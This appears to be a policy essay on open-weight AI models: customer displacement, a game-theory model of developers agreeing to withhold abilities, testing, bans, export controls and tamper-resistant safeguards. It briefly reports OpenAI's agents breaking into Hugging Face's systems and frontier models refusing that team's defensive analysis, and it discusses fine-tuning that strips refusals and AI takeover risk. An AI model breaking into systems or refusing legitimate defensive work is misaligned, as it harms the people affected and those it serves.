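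Spending on the gateway is evidence against large-scale displacement. Anthropic received 65% of it in May, 61% in June and 65% in July. Open-weight developers received less than 4% in June, when Fable was unavailable for most of the month, and 8.6% in July, when it was back. Vercel attributes more than 90% of that increase to Z.ai and Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3 in July. The release of a good new open-weight model seems to have moved more spending to open-weight developers than Fable's absence did.

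The withdrawal is an imperfect test of an agreement. Customers had used Fable for three days, so few had built anything on it. Withdrawing a model they had relied on for a year would probably displace more of them. An agreement to delay a release should displace fewer, because customers would not lose a model they already use. Closed rivals stayed on sale in June, but an agreement would restrict them too. The evidence does not show that displacement reached 25%, but it can't rule this out for Fable's own users, and none of the figures show what the few attackers did.

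### Where lost customers and revenue go

The June figures do support one reply to the backfire argument, which is that many people wait or use an older closed model. Some prefer the older model even when they have a choice. Willison (2026) reproduces data from Ramp, which issues credit cards to businesses, showing that Opus 4.8 had the largest share of spending on Anthropic's models in July, at 28%, although Fable had been back all month. Waiting or using an older model lowers *s*, but older models still do some harm, which lowers the threshold too.

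Another reply to the backfire argument is that careless developers may not gain all the revenue that careful ones lose. Open-weight models on Vercel's gateway cost about a seventh as much per token as those of the leading closed developers, so a customer who moves a $1,000 monthly bill to one of them and uses the same number of tokens pays about $140. The publisher of the weights may not receive even that, since anyone can host the model. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose revenue if they delay releases but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

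Open-weight developers may also struggle to exploit an opening, as Moonshot did when K3 drew more customers than the company's computers could serve. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. She thinks fear of losing a race to China leads people to overreact to selective evidence and has become a standing argument against regulation.

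Still, more customers may switch to other models each time developers withhold one. *Quantitative Analysis* describes how companies learned from the June shutdown to keep a second model ready in case a supplier disappears. A company that has already connected its software to GLM can switch in minutes the next time. Customers have less reason to prepare this way if developers announce a narrow restriction in advance than if they suddenly lose a whole model.

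### Why members leave

An agreement that reduces harm can still collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two closed developers, A and B, each have a model with an ability that no open-weight model matches. Selling it would bring in 6 a month in total, which they would split if both sold it. If either sells it, the attacks that follow cost each of them 4 a month in lawsuits, new regulation and harm that they care about. An outsider may later publish an open-weight model with the same ability. The attacks then happen whatever A and B do, and competition cuts total sales to 2 a month.

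| | Both withhold | Only one sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model has the ability | 0 each | Seller 2, the other −4 | −1 each |
| The outsider has published it | −4 each | Seller −2, the other −4 | −3 each |

Before the outsider publishes, A does better by selling whether or not B sells. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B withholds, and −1 instead of −4 if B sells. B is in the same position, so both sell and get −1 each, although both would prefer to withhold and get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which makes the agreement worthwhile but unstable. After the outsider publishes, both developers do better if both sell than if both withhold, so the agreement no longer benefits them. It is then ineffective, or self-defeating if the customers they turn away do more harm with the unmonitored model.

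Karnofsky doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma at all, and the table helps to show why. Let *c* be the monthly cost of attacks to each developer, which is 4 in the example. If *c* is below 3, a developer's half of the sales is worth more than the damage, so it would rather both sell than both withhold and has no reason to sign. That fits his description of companies that would welcome a rival's pause.

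If *c* is above 6, a developer would not sell first even if it could get away with it. It would sell only if it expected its rival to do so, so a conditional promise may be enough. Anthropic has made a conditional promise to match careful rivals, which for extremely capable models includes delaying development and deployment until it has caught up with their precautions.

Between 3 and 6, the dilemma remains, but fear of retaliation can hold the agreement together. If A breaks it and B follows a month later, A gains 2 in the first month and then gets −1 a month, instead of 0, until an open-weight model matches the ability. If the chance of that happening is *p* each month, A can expect (1 − *p*) / *p* months of losses. When *p* is one in four, the average wait is four months, and A loses 3 on average to gain 2, so it is better off keeping the agreement. When *p* is one in two, the average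 wait is two months, and A loses only 1 on average to gain 2, so it breaks the agreement. A breaks even when the average wait is three months. A shorter lag therefore reduces what an agreement can achieve and makes its members more likely to break it.

The threat of retaliation works only if B notices a sale. B would soon hear of a public launch but might not hear of a private sale to a few customers. It also helps that nobody knows when the open-weight model will arrive. If A and B knew the date, both would plan to sell in the last month, when there is no time left to retaliate. Each would then have a reason to sell a month earlier, and so on back to the start.

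A member can also leave by rewriting its promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had called the old policy binding. The critic argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as permanent.

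A rival deciding whether to rely on such a promise has the same problem as the critic. In the example, a contract or law that fined the first seller more than 2 a month would remove the gain from selling first, if someone could detect the sale. The fine would not apply to the outsider, who signed nothing and can publish the weights at any time.

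## Proposals to test, restrict or compete with open-weight releases

Fines can punish developers who break an agreement, but not outsiders who publish weights. Several proposals would instead have governments deal with the publishers, their customers or their competitors. None can lower the floor, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. At best, a proposal slows the floor's rise or makes open-weight models safer at the same level of ability. A proposal that does neither leaves closed developers with the same choice about what to withhold.

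The strongest open-weight model sets the floor, so a rule slows the floor's rise only if it binds the developer that would have published the next model to raise it. If a rule had stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, the best downloadable score on Artificial Analysis's index would probably have stayed well below K3.1 Pro's until another developer raised it. Applying the same rule to OpenAI's gpt-oss would not have changed the best score.

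### The case against restriction

The open letter of July 2026 began with 25 signatories. In *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, the Chinese blog FuneralAI later counted more than 270 and noted that Washington had not banned Kimi K3. The blog doubted that so many companies would have defended K3 if its weights had been closed.

The signatories concede the risks but argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair.

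Hugging Face, which signed the letter, had just had an experience that supports the letter's argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month, its team tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A programme for vetted defenders might also have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had already been a member.

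Replying for Anthropic, Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology.

Open-weight models may also benefit safety research without a higher floor. In 2025, one researcher found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek-R1 itself, though they had used much smaller open models. Another researcher expected large models to become more useful to safety researchers as the tools improved.

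### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether open models pose more risk.

A common test would still be harder for open-weight models to pass. A closed developer can point to its filters and account monitoring, while the publisher of weights has to show that the model is safe after someone has removed its refusals. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. The central disagreement is whether a common test would penalise open models or only measure a real difference between them and closed ones.

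Testing provides information, but it slows the floor's rise only if a failed test stops publication. CAISI, the American testing centre, has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to CNAS (2026), but people could still download it.

The tests would also have to bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Amodei acknowledges this and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because such cooperation is in China's interest. However, the US government has exempted even American open-weight models from its voluntary tests.

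Biology would be a good place to start release tests, partly because open models may already be close to closed ones in general biological skill. In Moonshot's own results, reproduced by IT之家, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, against 81.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model listed. A general score is weak evidence of how much a model could help someone make weapons, so a release test would need to measure that danger directly.

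### Bans on using Chinese models

In November the Republican chairs of two House committees urged the Trump administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In July some officials had reportedly considered a broader ban on use by all American companies.

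Amodei objects that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect companies like his from competition without reducing misuse. A ban also would not address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's. The most dangerous of these might be a secret model for the Chinese military that no American company would ever use.

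A ban would therefore leave the floor where it is. It might slow the floor's rise slightly by depriving Chinese developers of customers and licence fees, but it would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered. The R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider "actually controls the capability" or only determines who can use it easily, and a ban of this kind would do only the latter.

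Bans make more sense as protection for the people who use the models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) focuses on companies that build Chinese models into products with access to sensitive data. According to the Manhattan Institute, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. A hospital has good reason to care about such flaws, but they don't affect what attackers can download.

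### Export controls on weights

The American controls of January 2025 covered only unpublished weights and had little effect before the government began withdrawing the controls that May. The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline also applied to a closed model. Neither measure slowed the rise of the floor, and the June order temporarily kept a closed developer from choosing its own customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which for weights means before publication.

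China is better placed to act at that point because its companies publish the models that set the floor. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and core technology of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three tests.

| Test in the Chinese draft | Which Chinese models met it in October 2026 |
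|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations in training | None released; the largest used about a fifth as many |
| At least 2 trillion parameters (weights) | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max |
| Among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models also trained on "important data", which covers information that could endanger national security if leaked.

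The draft exempts weights that are already public, so developers may publish large models before the rule takes effect, which would raise the floor in the short run. They could also keep models just under 2 trillion parameters to avoid the rule. According to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let exports proceed once the company registers them. If officials keep that promise, the rule would add paperwork without slowing the floor's rise.

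The Chinese government's intentions are uncertain. Cheung and Wang (2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*) expect it to let developers publish basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Webster (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) thinks Beijing has yet to decide, and points out that Xi Jinping called for both more openness and "security and controllability" in the same July speech.

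### Signs that Chinese developers are closing their best models

In July the Chinese commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), citing Reuters. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the October draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights.

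Alibaba's choices have changed too. In August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within a week of launch (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). In November it did not release the weights of its successor, Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had also removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills, while keeping data for defensive work, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Removing that data doesn't establish why Alibaba kept the weights closed, and it may have had commercial reasons.

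Alibaba's decision probably made little difference to the floor in coding. Alibaba reported a score of 75.7 for Qwen4-Max on the coding test DeepSWE, but Moonshot reported 77.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max was far behind K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot, by contrast, published K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, three weeks after the Chinese draft appeared. One developer closing its flagship while another publishes a stronger model is weak evidence of a general retreat from open-weight releases.

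If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing their best models, the floor would stay where it was until someone else, perhaps Mistral or an American company, published something better. Closed developers elsewhere would have more time to prepare defenders. But Chinese companies could still sell the same abilities through their own services, as Alibaba does, so an agreement among American companies alone might achieve little. A company that keeps control of its model can, though, refuse requests, ban customers and join an agreement later.

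### American open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

Other proposals would have the United States compete with Chinese open models instead of restricting them. Hedlin wants the country to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the two House chairs want the government to give American developers of these models more computing power.

American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any lab using it be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute argues that developers turn to Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

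The institute's conditions are hard to satisfy together. The models must beat Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the labs' intellectual property. The institute thinks such models are possible but calls the range "narrow".

The effect on the floor depends on how long each lab waits before publishing its weights. Suppose open-weight models take four months to match a new closed flagship. If the lab publishes the flagship's weights after twelve months, open models will have matched it about eight months earlier, so the release won't raise the floor, but few customers would choose it for its abilities. If the lab publishes after two months, its model will be stronger than the Chinese models, but the floor will rise two months sooner than it otherwise would. A lab could avoid this tradeoff by competing on reliability and resistance to hijacking, while leaving out dangerous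 abilities that no open model has. Ordinary users would then have a safer choice, though attackers could still download the Chinese models.

The safe harbour could also help closed developers withhold abilities jointly. Competitors who promise one another not to sell something risk an antitrust case, and the proposal would give them legal protection to cooperate on safety. But if the release schedule made no exception for such an agreement, members might have to publish abilities they had promised to withhold.

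### Safeguards that survive a download

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards hard to remove, even for someone who can fine-tune the weights. Fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Amodei lists modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, among several methods that may be promising. In principle, it keeps certain skills in separate parts of a model, so that a developer can leave out the dangerous ones before publishing. Amodei gives no figures for how well it works.

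Filtering training data has a similar purpose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score of any downloadable model on Moonshot's internal hacking test. Releasing an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have raised the highest score by 4.8 points, but the filtered version that Moonshot published did not raise it.

But on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, the filtered K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 against 54.4 for GLM-5.3, according to IT之家. The table has no ExploitBench score for the DeepSeek model. Filtering may have slowed the rise in scores on that test, but it probably did not prevent it.

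Protecting one open model from tampering helps against deliberate misuse only if no unprotected open model has the same dangerous ability, because attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to use. Tamper resistance would therefore slow the floor's rise most if the leading publishers adopted it before their models acquired a dangerous ability. It would also have to withstand well-funded attackers, since one skilled team can remove the protection and republish the model for everyone.

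### When a release is worth opposing

Some people who worry about AI escaping human control think even dangerous open releases may be worth tolerating for a time. In 2025, one safety researcher argued this about open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated, with great uncertainty, that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping all such models closed with good safeguards, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic.

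He weighed those deaths against two benefits. Outside researchers can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, and the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. He thought these benefits probably reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths. He still declined to campaign for such releases, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit was uncertain. But he advised people concerned mainly about takeover not to campaign against the releases either, partly because open weights are popular and opposing them would use up political influence.

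The calculation is fragile because it depends on changes in probability too small to measure. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, about four billion people, then reducing its probability by one in 40,000 would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Open-weight models also help people outside the leading companies make AI more capable, which would cancel the benefit if it raised the probability of a takeover by the same amount.

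He expected open release to become bad once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. Open release would also look worse if closed companies gave safety researchers better access, since open weights would then add less.

One argument for opposing earlier releases is that doing so would set a precedent before the dangerous ones arrive. He doubted that the precedent would be worth the fight. He favoured pressing publishers to filter virology out of their training data, test their models properly and support screening of DNA orders. He also favoured pressing all companies to keep their existing safety commitments.
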